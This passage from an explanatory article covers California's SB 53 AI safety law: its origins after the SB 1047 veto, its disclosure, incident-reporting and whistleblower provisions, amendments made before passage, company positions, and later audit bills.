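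The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, announced the changes that July. Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as co-sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

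SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute. Unlike SB 1047, it has no rule making developers liable for catastrophic harm. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025) drew this contrast, but it described SB 1047 as creating liability for "any harms", which omits the limits in the final text.

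The legislature softened SB 53 further before passing it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI told Newsom that AI companies should have to comply only with federal standards.

SB 53 does not fix the problem Newsom put at the center of his veto. Like SB 1047, it applies only to the largest companies, so it would not cover a dangerous model from a small developer. His willingness to sign it suggests that he cared more about what SB 1047 required of developers than about how it selected them.

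The new law, SB 53, is closer to something Ball had proposed. After the veto, he suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, and named transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and audits of frontier models as candidates. SB 53 contains the first two. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which outline a framework for independent audits of AI systems.
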